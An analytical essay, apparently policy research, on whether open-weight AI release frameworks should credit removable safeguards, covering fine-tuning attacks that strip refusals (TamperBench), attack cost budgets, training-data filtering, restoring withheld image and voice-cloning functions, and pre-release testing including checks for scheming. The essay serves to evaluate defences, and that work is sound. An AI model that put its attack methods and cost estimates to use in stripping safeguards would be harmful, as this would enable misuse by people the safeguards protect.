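*TamperBench*, the broadest independent test, attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, with 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a model that complies with everything but has lost its abilities is little use to an attacker. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

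Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12, but the model's general score had fallen from about 45% to 18% before any attack. The researchers themselves also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

Some defences did better against a much weaker attack that used few training steps and only 2% harmful data. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, it cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. This is useful protection against accidents and low-effort tampering, but full-strength attacks still raised the score of every model in this comparison to at least 0.82.

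*TamperBench* mostly covers models with up to eight billion parameters, but two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion, were about as easy to tamper with. It tests whether models still refuse harmful requests after tampering. It does not cover safeguards that keep harmful knowledge out of the model, such as filtering its training data.

An attacker may not have to train the model at all. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used simpler, well-known methods to attack models that researchers had protected against harmful fine-tuning. The attack success rate rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the case. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure because people running a model themselves can manipulate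 its prompts or internal calculations with far fewer resources.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that developers cannot replace this testing with a proof that the harmful information is gone. They construct a simple model that contains no information about a task, by a standard mathematical measure, yet learns it in one training step. They also rewrite a language model's weights to make later training faster or slower without changing the model's answers. Two models that behave identically at release can therefore differ greatly in how long their safeguards will last.

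Petropoulos and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss these techniques and want developers to invest more in them. That seems right for research, but a company deciding whether to release a model has to rely on what the techniques can do now.

### Three rules compared

A framework could count removable safeguards in full, ignore them, or count only what survives an attack of a stated size. The choice can determine whether a model is released. In an invented example, the threshold is a score of 60 on a test of hazardous skills. The model scores 12 as shipped, 41 after the best attack possible for $1,000, and 72 either after the best attack possible for $100,000 or with no safeguards.

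| Rule | Score that counts | Decision | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 12 | Publish | The weights and the test |
| No credit | 72 | Withhold | The score without safeguards, how the developer obtained it, and the threshold |
| Credit up to $1,000 | 41 | Publish | The budget, the permitted attacks and the results of every attempt |
| Credit up to $100,000 | 72 | Withhold | The same, with far more testing |

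Giving removable safeguards full credit is the easiest rule to check, because anyone can download the model and repeat the test. But the test covers only the model as released, and a determined attacker will remove the safeguards before using it. The rule makes sense for accidental harm if the developer also tests the model after ordinary, harmless fine-tuning. For deliberate, catastrophic misuse, it would let a developer release almost any model trained to refuse.

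Under a no-credit rule, the developer can test the model from before it added safeguards, along with versions it has fine-tuned for dangerous tasks, so it doesn't have to guess how hard the safeguards are to remove. Outsiders can check the release decision only if the developer publishes those scores and the threshold. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly evaluating models without their safeguards.

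If removable safeguards get no credit, a better safeguard would never change the outcome. A company that found one that cost $10 million to remove would still have to withhold the model, so companies would have less reason to look for better safeguards.

Crediting safeguards only against attacks up to a stated budget would avoid this. Qi and colleagues describe a similar rating for safes, in which a TL-15 label certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. But unlike a burglar, who opens only one safe, a person who removes a safeguard from public weights can remove it for everyone by sharing the altered copy. The budget therefore has to cover the most that anyone likely to share an altered copy would spend, even if most attackers could afford much less.

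### Making an attack budget checkable

A budget means little unless the framework also specifies which attacks it covers. Rosati and colleagues distinguish a guarantee against one attack from a guarantee against a family of attacks, which must hold against the fastest one. Similarly, if the budget *B* is a sum of money, the safeguard counts only if *C* > *B*, where *C* is the cost of the cheapest attack in the family that brings the model over the threshold. Tse and colleagues would include every change to the safeguards that someone with the weights could make, such as merging models, compressing them, or training a new model on their answers. The work of Kuo and colleagues is a reason to also include attacks that involve no training.

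*C* has to include failed attempts. Reporting that an attack "usually fails" can be accurate but of little use, because an attacker can try again. If a $10 attack works one time in five, an attacker who spends $100 on ten attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success.

The price of a training step also matters. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps on a small model cost about $200, so 500 steps would cost about $10. If the price rose in proportion to model size, the same attack on a model a hundred times larger would cost about $1,000. But the post's author knows of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes with size, so developers can't yet infer the durability of a large model's safeguards from tests on a small one.

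Thorough testing costs much more than a single attack. *TamperBench* uses nine attacks with 40 settings each, or 360 runs, and repeating each run with five seeds would bring the total to 1,800. At $10 a run, that is $18,000 for a small model, and at $1,000 a run it is $1.8 million. A large developer could afford this, but a university group probably could not.

The testers should come from outside the company, know how the safeguard works, and get the weights before the public does. They should report the worst result as well as the average, and how the safeguard affects the model's useful abilities. It would also help to show how the safeguard weakens as an attack proceeds. *TamperTest*, a testing tool presented at ICLR 2026, tracks this throughout fine-tuning and condenses it into one score. The score makes comparison easier, but a framework with a budget needs the whole curve to show whether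 the safeguard fails before or after the budget runs out.

Finally, the attack budget should be set for a specific date. If the cost of an attack halves every year, a safeguard that has to withstand a $100,000 attack three years after release must withstand an $800,000 attack at release.

No published defence has come close to this in independent tests. Several hundred steps of retraining on a small model cost perhaps $10, which is less than many hobbyists would spend. For now, then, if the attack budget matches what people who share altered copies would spend, the test would lead to the same decisions as giving safeguards no credit. Meta could adopt such a rule by adding retraining to the attacks behind its 40% figure and stating how much the attackers may spend. Until a safeguard passes that test, a model that is under the threshold only because of its refusals should stay on the company's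 own servers.

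## Leaving a capability out of training: Kimi K3.1 Pro and filtered data

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so an attacker who removes the refusals can use that knowledge. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous material by leaving it out of the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from part of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It announced the model in October 2026 and published the weights in November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own hacking test. A version trained with the cyberattack material left in solved 90.5%, and the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

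### What Moonshot cut

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more post-training, according to its launch post on the Kimi website. The newsletter article *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest summary of the post's cybersecurity section. As Moonshot scaled up post-training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company traced this to security material in the general mid-training data and a group of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Mid-training is a stage after the main pretraining in which developers give more weight to high-quality and specialised text. Moonshot removed the security material and the security tasks but kept the general coding tasks.

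The test covers recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. It gets three attempts at each task.

Removing the security data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but about five sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3 remained. The score rose 48 points above Kimi K3's, and it would have risen 57 without the cuts.

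An attacker could also make up the difference by trying more often. If attempts were independent and all the tasks equally hard, the released model would need four or five attempts to match what the unfiltered version did in three. The correction for similarity between attempts used in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, with an α of 0.5, would raise that to about six.

Moonshot's stated goal is to avoid releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", not to achieve a low score (quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*, 2026). Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above that model to below it. Moonshot also says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been available for at least three months. Maier points out that outsiders cannot check the comparison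 because the test is internal.

The cuts also came late in the model's training. K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, so it inherited whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security. Moonshot had already published Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, as the blogger Willison (2026) noted. Someone who wants a version without the cuts can also start from those weights, although they would have to repeat much of Moonshot's work. Both models have 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes further training expensive.

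Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much of the lost skill fine-tuning would restore. Moonshot could measure this more easily than anyone else because it has the data it removed and an uncut version of the model to compare against, so it could tell when the skill had fully returned.

### Teaching a model what it never learned

Che and colleagues needed only sixteen steps of fine-tuning to undo unlearning in a small model, because the knowledge was still in the weights. If a model has never learned a subject, the attacker has to teach it, which requires suitable documents, the expertise to choose them, and the computing power to train on them.

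An attacker can also supply the missing facts without any training, by putting them in the prompt or connecting the model to a search engine. Filtering is therefore a strong safeguard only if the missing knowledge takes a lot of training to add and is hard to provide while the model is running.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested both routes in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models differed only in their safeguards and in what the researchers had removed from the data. They targeted knowledge related to biological weapons, which they measured with harmless stand-in questions.

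### How the filter worked

The researchers wanted a filter that used little enough compute to run on hundreds of millions of documents. They first had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 scientific documents on dual-use biology, meaning research that people could use for good or harm. A simple program then searched the training data for those terms. More than 90% of documents contained too few of them to need further review.

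A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, could then identify which of the remaining documents were actually about the target subject. This second stage took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the main model.

The researchers compared two versions of the filter. The stricter one skipped the second stage and discarded everything the term search had flagged, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in the final training phase. The looser one used the second stage only in the final phase, where it removed about 5% of the documents. Both versions discarded a lot of harmless biology, because the researchers preferred removing too much to missing something dangerous.

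The researchers also had to fix the test. Its questions came from WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark with four answer options per question, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, the model judged each answer without seeing the others.

On that second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The researchers found no loss of ability on 53 unrelated topics from a general knowledge test or on tests of common sense and reading.

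### What the filtered models withstood

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the documents about dual-use biology, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models nothing about dual-use biology.

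Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, conclude that an attacker can recover the lost performance within 10,000 steps. That is far more than the several hundred steps that the best safeguards added after training survive, but the attack is still cheap. They calculate that one such attack took about ten hours on a single data-centre processor and cost about $50. An attacker would also have to assemble the documents, which for some subjects may cost more than the computing.

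Supplying the facts in the prompt was easier still. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each one with and without the abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents when both were used together.

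O'Brien and colleagues offer the reassurance that an attacker who can find the right document could read it without a model's help. That holds for a single fact that anyone could look up. It is less convincing for a novice who doesn't know which of fifty papers matters, or can't follow them, because a capable model can do the searching and explaining. In OpenAI's tests, browsing also helped gpt-oss with questions about tacit knowledge in biology.

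The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by mixing false statements about the subject into the training data. This mostly failed, and the false documents often raised the models' scores on the target questions. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

### Suppressing a subject during training

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a way to make filtering harder to undo. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the documents with the most medical content, up to a fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text.

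They measured resistance by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering whole documents | Filtering single tokens | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
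| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression increased the fine-tuning needed 20-fold, and its advantage over filtering grew with model size. The model's general ability changed little, although it lost some knowledge of biology, the field closest to medicine.

The absolute numbers are small, however. The largest model had trained on roughly 20 billion tokens, so 2.09 million is about one ten-thousandth of its training. With filtering alone, 100,000 tokens were enough, about the length of a novel. The gap between this figure and the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* shows how much the result depends on the measure. A model can probably learn to predict the wording of medical papers well before it learns the facts a quiz would test. A developer that reports how long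 its filter lasted therefore has to specify which skill it measured.

Other researchers have tried to confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can delete that part before release. The developer could then keep the full model for users it trusts. Maiwald and colleagues see this as an advantage over filtering, which produces only the weaker model.

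### Biological models released with data left out

Some developers of specialised biological models already filter their training data. These models learn from genetic or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text, and scientists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation changes a protein. Developers usually publish the weights. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins.

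In ESM3-open, the exclusion made predictions about mutations in viral proteins substantially worse and hardly affected predictions about other proteins. In a 2025 Anthropic study of language models, filtering likewise weakened the model on the filtered subject and left the rest of its performance largely intact. Other researchers later found that fine-tuning Evo 2 on viral genomes improved some of the capabilities the exclusion was meant to limit. They could not tell how much of the lost ability had returned, because nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

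Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, made that comparison with another family of models. They trained versions of ESM-2, a protein model, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

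The average hid large differences between viruses. Most of the lost skill concerned a single virus family, and the filter made almost no difference for several others. A developer that reported only the average might wrongly conclude that the filter had protected against every virus of concern.

Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, for at most about $80 of computing even in the largest model. It weakened the model on other proteins, but too little to deter anyone. The cost rose with model size, which is encouraging, but it was very low to begin with. The removed sequences came from a public database, so an attacker could have found them without much trouble.

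### Facts and skills

Filtering assumes that a developer can separate a dangerous capability from a model's general ability. The evidence is better in biology than in hacking. *Deep Ignorance* lowered scores on one test of dangerous biology knowledge to about chance without measurable harm to other abilities. Moonshot's cuts to the training data removed a sixth of the improvement in hacking skill, which still ended up far above its previous level.

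One likely reason is that some of the danger in biology depends on specific facts, such as an organism's properties or an experiment's result, that a model cannot easily work out from its other knowledge. These facts also appear in fairly few documents with a distinctive vocabulary, so searching for a list of terms finds most of those documents.

Hacking draws much more on skills that programmers use every day. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, form a theory of how it fails, run experiments and keep going after several failures, just as people do when they debug software. Training a model to be good at ordinary programming therefore teaches it a large part of hacking, even if the word "exploit" never appears in the data. The earlier cases fit this explanation. Poor working habits held gpt-oss back in its cyber tests, and GLM-5.3 improved at software engineering and exploitation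 together.

Moonshot's test also gives the model most of the facts it needs, including the source code and a hint, so the model has to reason about the flaw but doesn't have to remember it. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering fails when the relevant information is in the prompt, as in this test.

Still, the two cases differ in too many ways to settle the question. *Deep Ignorance* filtered data from the start of training, while Moonshot filtered only the later stages, after pretraining had probably taught the model a good deal about security. Removing security material from a model's entire training might have a much larger effect, but it might also make the model worse at writing secure code and less useful to the defenders Moonshot hopes to help with old and neglected software.

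The tests differ too. *Deep Ignorance* tested its models' knowledge of facts, which filtering should affect most, while Moonshot tested whether its model could complete a task. Biology also involves practical skills, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, and a model with good general scientific reasoning might keep those skills after its developer had removed the dangerous facts. A filtered biology model could then fail WMDP-Bio and still substantially help someone with the right papers.

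Incomplete filtering may achieve little in either field. OpenAI's cuts to the biology data for gpt-oss, for example, seem to have had little effect. A large model may learn a fact from only a few documents, so the ones a filter misses can matter more than how many it removes.

### What to ask of a filtered model

Filtering changes a release decision only when the threshold lies between the filtered and unfiltered scores. For K3.1 Pro, those scores are 81 and 90.5 on Moonshot's test. At a threshold of 75, the company would have to withhold both versions. At 95, it could publish either, leaving aside any margin.

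Suppose the threshold is 85. The released model scores four points below it, but the unfiltered version shows that the same base model can exceed it with the right training. To treat K3.1 Pro as safe to publish under such a rule, Moonshot would have to show that restoring those four points costs more than the attackers it worries about would spend.

The developer should therefore fine-tune the filtered model on the data it removed until the capability returns, and report the cost in a form that can be compared with the framework's attack budget. A test that stops after a fixed number of steps gives only a minimum cost. If the removed material is easy to find in public, the developer should count only the cost of computing. If the material is scarce, the difficulty of collecting it is part of the protection, so the developer can count that too if it explains its estimate.

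The tests should also give the model relevant documents and a search tool, both before and after fine-tuning, since no defence in *Deep Ignorance* survived the combination. They should include realistic tasks as well as factual questions, and report results for each threat separately, so that a good average does not hide a virus family or type of attack on which the filter had little effect.

If the filtered model stays below the threshold through all of this, the framework should give the filter credit. Otherwise, the company should use the score from the strongest attack, as it would for refusal training. On present evidence, most filtered models would exceed the threshold under attack whenever their unfiltered versions exceeded it, because the published costs of recovering the capability are below $100. Those costs are for models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and the cost for a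 model the size of K3.1 Pro could be many times higher. Moonshot would have to measure that cost before relying on it.

Outsiders need to know at which stage the developer filtered the data, how much it removed and how often the filter made mistakes. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none said precisely what they had removed or how they had checked that it worked. Publishing the removed documents would give attackers a ready-made training set, so it would be safer for the developer to share the documents confidentially with an outside evaluator. The British and American government institutes would be natural evaluators for K3.1 Pro, because they had already tested its predecessor for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

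A framework also has to address filtering much earlier than other safeguards. A company can add refusal training in the last weeks before release, but it cannot remove a subject from pretraining data the model has already learned from. If tests show that the filter missed too much, the company has to repeat the training from the point where the material went in, or withhold the weights. The framework should therefore require the company to decide what to leave out and try the filter on smaller models before the main training run begins.

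## Keeping back part of a model: Meta's Chameleon and other partial releases

Data filtering has to happen before or during training, but a developer with a finished model can still leave part of it out of the download. Meta took this approach with Chameleon, a family of models released on 18 June 2024 that could read and produce both text and images. The published versions accepted both but produced only text. The following month, a research group showed that a little retraining could restore image output.

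### What Meta held back

Meta (2024) announced the release of "key components" of two Chameleon models, with 7 and 34 billion parameters, under a research-only licence. Meta had given the models safety training, but wrote that "risks remain" and that it was not releasing the image generation model "at this time". It did not name the risks. Meta had not yet published a safety framework, so there was no public threshold to compare the model with.

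Chameleon represents both text and images as tokens, and a single network predicts them one after another, as *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) explains. To make a picture, the network predicts 1,024 image tokens, which a decoder converts into a viewable image. Meta trained the network on about 10 trillion tokens of mixed text and images.

### How Anole restored the images

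Chern, Su and colleagues (2024), in *ANOLE*, reasoned that a model trained on so many images should still be able to generate them. They started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Chameleon and retrained only the image-token entries in its final layer, which scores every possible next token. They froze the rest of the model.

The training changed fewer than 40 million parameters, less than 0.6% of the model. It used 5,859 images and took about 30 minutes on eight A100 processors. At $2 per processor-hour, the computing would cost about $8, not counting the researchers' time or failed attempts.

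The resulting model, Anole, could draw a scene from a description and write a recipe with pictures of the steps. Chern and colleagues judged its output only by looking at examples and did not compare it with Meta's unreleased version, so it is unclear how much of the original quality they recovered. Almost a year later, other researchers found Anole good enough to use as the base model in *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025).

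The group published the new weights, the data and the training code, so nobody else had to repeat the work. It also warned that it had not trained the image output to be safe. Meta's precaution led to a public image generator that probably had weaker safeguards than one Meta itself would have released.

### Disabling a function or leaving out its parameters

Meta blocked Chameleon's image output but left most of what the network had learned about images in the released weights. Fine-tuning undid the block as easily as it undoes refusal training, which also leaves the underlying capability in place. If a developer instead leaves out the parameters that perform a function, an attacker has to train replacements or find them elsewhere.

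Keeping back part of a model is difficult when the same parameters are used for many tasks. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAM, which adds modules to a network and, during pretraining, directs what the model learns about a dangerous subject into one of them. The developer would have to delete that module before publishing the weights, because users could turn it back on if it were only switched off.

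Roland and colleagues tested models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They found that one model with removable modules could approximate several models, each trained with a different category of dangerous data filtered out. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, cautions that the tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could complete real tasks. Some dangerous abilities may also be too closely tied to general knowledge to separate.

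If these models behave like filtered ones, teaching them the missing subject may take just as little effort. Leaving parameters out is a better starting point than disabling a function, but the developer still has to measure how much effort it takes to replace them.

### Five things a developer can withhold

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) placed releases on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open. Chameleon and a complete set of weights would both count as "downloadable" on that scale. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) considered weights, code and data separately and asked whether people had the means to use each. Partial releases can be sorted further by the missing part, which largely determines what an attacker has to rebuild.

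| What the developer withholds | Example | Apparent reason | What rebuilding it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A type of output | Images from Meta's Chameleon, 2024 | Safety | A short fine-tuning run |
| A component | The voice encoder of Kyutai TTS, 2025 | Safety | An encoder that fits the model |
| The raw base model | The base of OpenAI's gpt-oss, 2025 | Unclear | Fine-tuning, for most misuse |
| The most capable variant | Meta's Muse Wonder, 2026 | Mixed | Training a comparable model |
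| Code | Microsoft's VibeVoice speech generator, 2025 | Safety | A saved copy, or rewriting it |

### Speech models without their encoders

A speech model that imitates people needs an encoder, which turns a recording of someone's voice into numbers the model can use. Without one, users can choose only from voices the developer has already encoded.

The French research laboratory Kyutai released a speech model in July 2025 that can match a voice from a ten-second sample. It withheld the encoder "to prevent abuse" (Kyutai, 2025) and supplied hundreds of ready-made voices instead. Kyutai had considered adding watermarks to mark the audio as artificial, but withholding the encoder was meant to be a longer-lasting safeguard. The model card, *tts 1.6b en fr*, explains that users can easily turn off watermarks in an open model, and that in early experiments, compressing and decompressing the audio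 with Kyutai's own software removed every existing kind.

Mistral withheld the same component from Voxtral TTS in March 2026, apparently for commercial reasons. The complete model can imitate a voice from three seconds of audio, according to *Voxtral TTS* (2026), and listeners in voice-cloning tests preferred it to an ElevenLabs product 68.4% of the time. People who download the model cannot clone voices because the release lacks the encoder weights, according to vLLM's guide to running it, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*.

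Mistral's model card, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, lists 20 preset voices and directs anyone who wants a different one to the company's own platform, without giving a safety reason. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* adds that the licence prohibits commercial use. Commercial users can instead pay Mistral $0.016 per 1,000 characters through its API.

A company's motive for withholding an encoder doesn't affect how hard the encoder is to replace. But a company that withholds one to protect its sales may publish it when sales no longer depend on it, without considering safety. A framework that counts the missing part as a safeguard should therefore require a safety review before the company publishes it, even if the company withheld it for commercial reasons.

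ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, left out the encoder when it released its speech model MegaTTS 3, citing security reasons, but an outsider has since made a compatible one. The public demonstration *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning* uses this replacement to copy voices from uploaded recordings. According to its description, the cloning works "pretty well for some specific use-cases". Making an encoder probably takes more skill than the retraining behind Anole, but once one person shares a working encoder, others can use it without making their own.

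Few thresholds apply to these partial releases. Most company frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, whereas the obvious dangers of voice cloning are impersonation and fraud. Meta's 2026 framework covers large-scale fraud but gives no figure for it, so a company applying the framework to a speech model would have to decide for itself how much withholding the encoder reduces the danger.

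### Base models, larger variants and code

OpenAI released the post-trained version of gpt-oss but not the base model, which has not been taught to refuse. Withholding the base model may deny competitors a convenient starting point, but it protects only slightly against misuse, because fine-tuning can remove the released model's refusals. A framework that requires worst-case fine-tuning already covers this case, so it doesn't need a separate threshold for the base model.

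Withholding the most capable variant, as Meta did with Muse Wonder for security and performance reasons, protects much more. If the larger model is a separate set of weights, people cannot recover it by retraining a few parameters of the smaller one. They would have to train something comparable, although GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 show that a capable team can improve public weights a great deal.

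Existing frameworks also handle this case best. Meta rates each model for each form of deployment, so publishing Muse Wonder later would require a new rating. For the other four kinds, a company has to rate a model with something missing, and neither Meta's framework nor OpenAI's explains how.

Most open-weight developers also keep back their training code. Rebuilding a whole training pipeline is expensive, but an attacker who only wants to modify finished weights can use standard fine-tuning software.

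Code for running a model is even easier to replace. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) records that the company released a speech generator on 25 August 2025 and removed its code on 5 September, after finding that people had used it in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". The page still links to the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter version, and volunteers maintain a copy of the code elsewhere. Removing the code made the model slightly less convenient to use, which may discourage casual misuse but not a determined fraudster.

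### Parts that people can put back together

In December 2025, Microsoft released a smaller VibeVoice model for real-time speech and took more care to prevent voice cloning. It supplied voices only in encoded form "to mitigate deepfake risks" and to shorten the delay before speech begins, according to a saved copy of its project page, *VibeVoice* (2025). The model card, *VibeVoice*, explains that Microsoft removed the acoustic tokenizer, the component that encodes recordings, so that users could not encode voices of their own.

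But the 1.5-billion-parameter model from August already contained an acoustic encoder. The Hugging Face user lemuriandezapada extracted it and posted it separately as *VibeVoice Embed*, without changing any weights. Microsoft's acoustic tokenizer is now also available on its own. According to Hugging Face's *VibeVoice Acoustic Tokenizer*, the site's main software library began to support it on 6 February 2026.

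Microsoft had an ordinary reason to publish the tokenizer. Microsoft's *VibeVoice AcousticTokenizer* describes it as a key component of both the speech generator and the speech recogniser, which has to encode recordings to transcribe them. It is unclear whether the public tokenizer works with the real-time model without further training, and Microsoft's release history lists no test of the two together. If they do work together, anyone can restore the function that Microsoft removed.

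Kyutai's newer model, Pocket TTS, made the missing encoder less important. It has only 100 million parameters and runs on an ordinary laptop. Kyutai says users can clone a voice from any audio sample when they run it on their own machine. A copy of the model card, Kyutai's *Pocket TTS*, shows that people must log in and accept conditions before downloading the model, but the conditions cannot stop someone who is willing to break them. The decision in 2025 to withhold the older model's encoder now protects mainly against people who want that model's voice quality.

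Rating each release separately can miss a risk that appears only when the parts are combined. In an invented example, a company sets a threshold of 50 on a test of voice fraud. Its speech model scores 10 without an encoder, because it can use only preset voices. The encoder alone scores 0, because it produces no speech. Together they score 70. If the company tested each part only on its own, it could publish both, in either order, without breaking its own rule.

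Meta's framework lists five forms of deployment, but releasing part of a model is not one of them. Tse and colleagues come closer to a solution. They want developers to retest the affected components after a material change, such as a change to the model's architecture or release method. They also want periodic reviews of whether small increases in risk have added up over successive releases. However, they set no threshold for a model with a missing part, and a developer might not repeat its tests when somebody else publishes that part.

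A simpler rule would be to rate the complete model first. If it is safely below the threshold, withholding a part makes no difference to the decision. If it is above, the company should count withholding the part as a safeguard only when the cheapest way to restore the missing function costs more than the framework's attack budget. An attacker could retrain the part, but the company should also check whether its own earlier releases or other people's contain a usable replacement.

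The company would need a list of every part it has published and what each works with. Before releasing a new part, it would test that part with each compatible one already public. With ten parts on the list, that means at most ten new pairs, which is manageable, although some dangerous combinations may involve three or more parts.

Because the earlier parts are already public, the company can hold back only the newest one, which may be the least dangerous, such as an encoder meant for transcription. A company that foresees this can train separate encoders for its recogniser and its speech generator, so that the encoder it publishes doesn't fit the model it wants to restrict. This would cost more than sharing one encoder, and somebody might still build an adapter to connect the published encoder to the restricted model, so the company would have to include that attack in its tests.

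## Inkling and the comparison with models already public

A developer may not need a lasting safeguard if its model adds little to what people can already download. Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, relied mainly on this argument when it published the complete weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026 and the smaller Inkling-Small on 30 July.

The company had reason to expect its models to pass such a test. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company was focusing on models customers can adapt, rather than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. It also used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training.

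### How Thinking Machines tested the models

Both models accept text, images and audio, and answer in text. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published after both releases, explains that neither model is among the most capable. The company therefore mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add "material incremental risk" beyond existing open-weight models. It also considered whether the models would make harm easier in other ways, since a model no more capable than existing ones might still be cheaper to run, easier to adapt, or better with sound and images.

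The company's own tests had three parts. The first covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and measured what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. The second covered direct requests for harmful content and harmful behaviour while using tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. In each part, both models' results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

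Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release:

- Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules for the model's behaviour.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, on subjects such as suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
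- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested.

According to Thinking Machines, the testers found no capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open models allow. When they assessed safeguards, they did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of other open models.

The company accepts that trained refusal is not a durable safeguard in an open model. It therefore fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests of weapons and cyber capabilities. These versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

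Thinking Machines describes training its models only to comply, whereas OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss for biology and hacking. The difference may be small for biology, judging by gpt-oss, but could matter more for cybersecurity, judging by GLM-5.3. Thinking Machines also offers Inkling on Tinker, its paid fine-tuning service, so it expects people to train the model further.

The company doesn't expect the same reasoning to work for its later models. It writes that as they approach the frontier, the balance between capability, accessibility, removable safeguards and society's defences will change, and its approach to safety "will need to change with it".

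### What outsiders can check

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives scores for refusing harmful requests but none for weapons or cyber capabilities, although the release decision depended on those capabilities. In *Inkling* (2026), the blogger Willison found the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

The general scores in the card and in Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) give the conclusion some indirect support. GLM-5.2 had been public for a month when Inkling came out.

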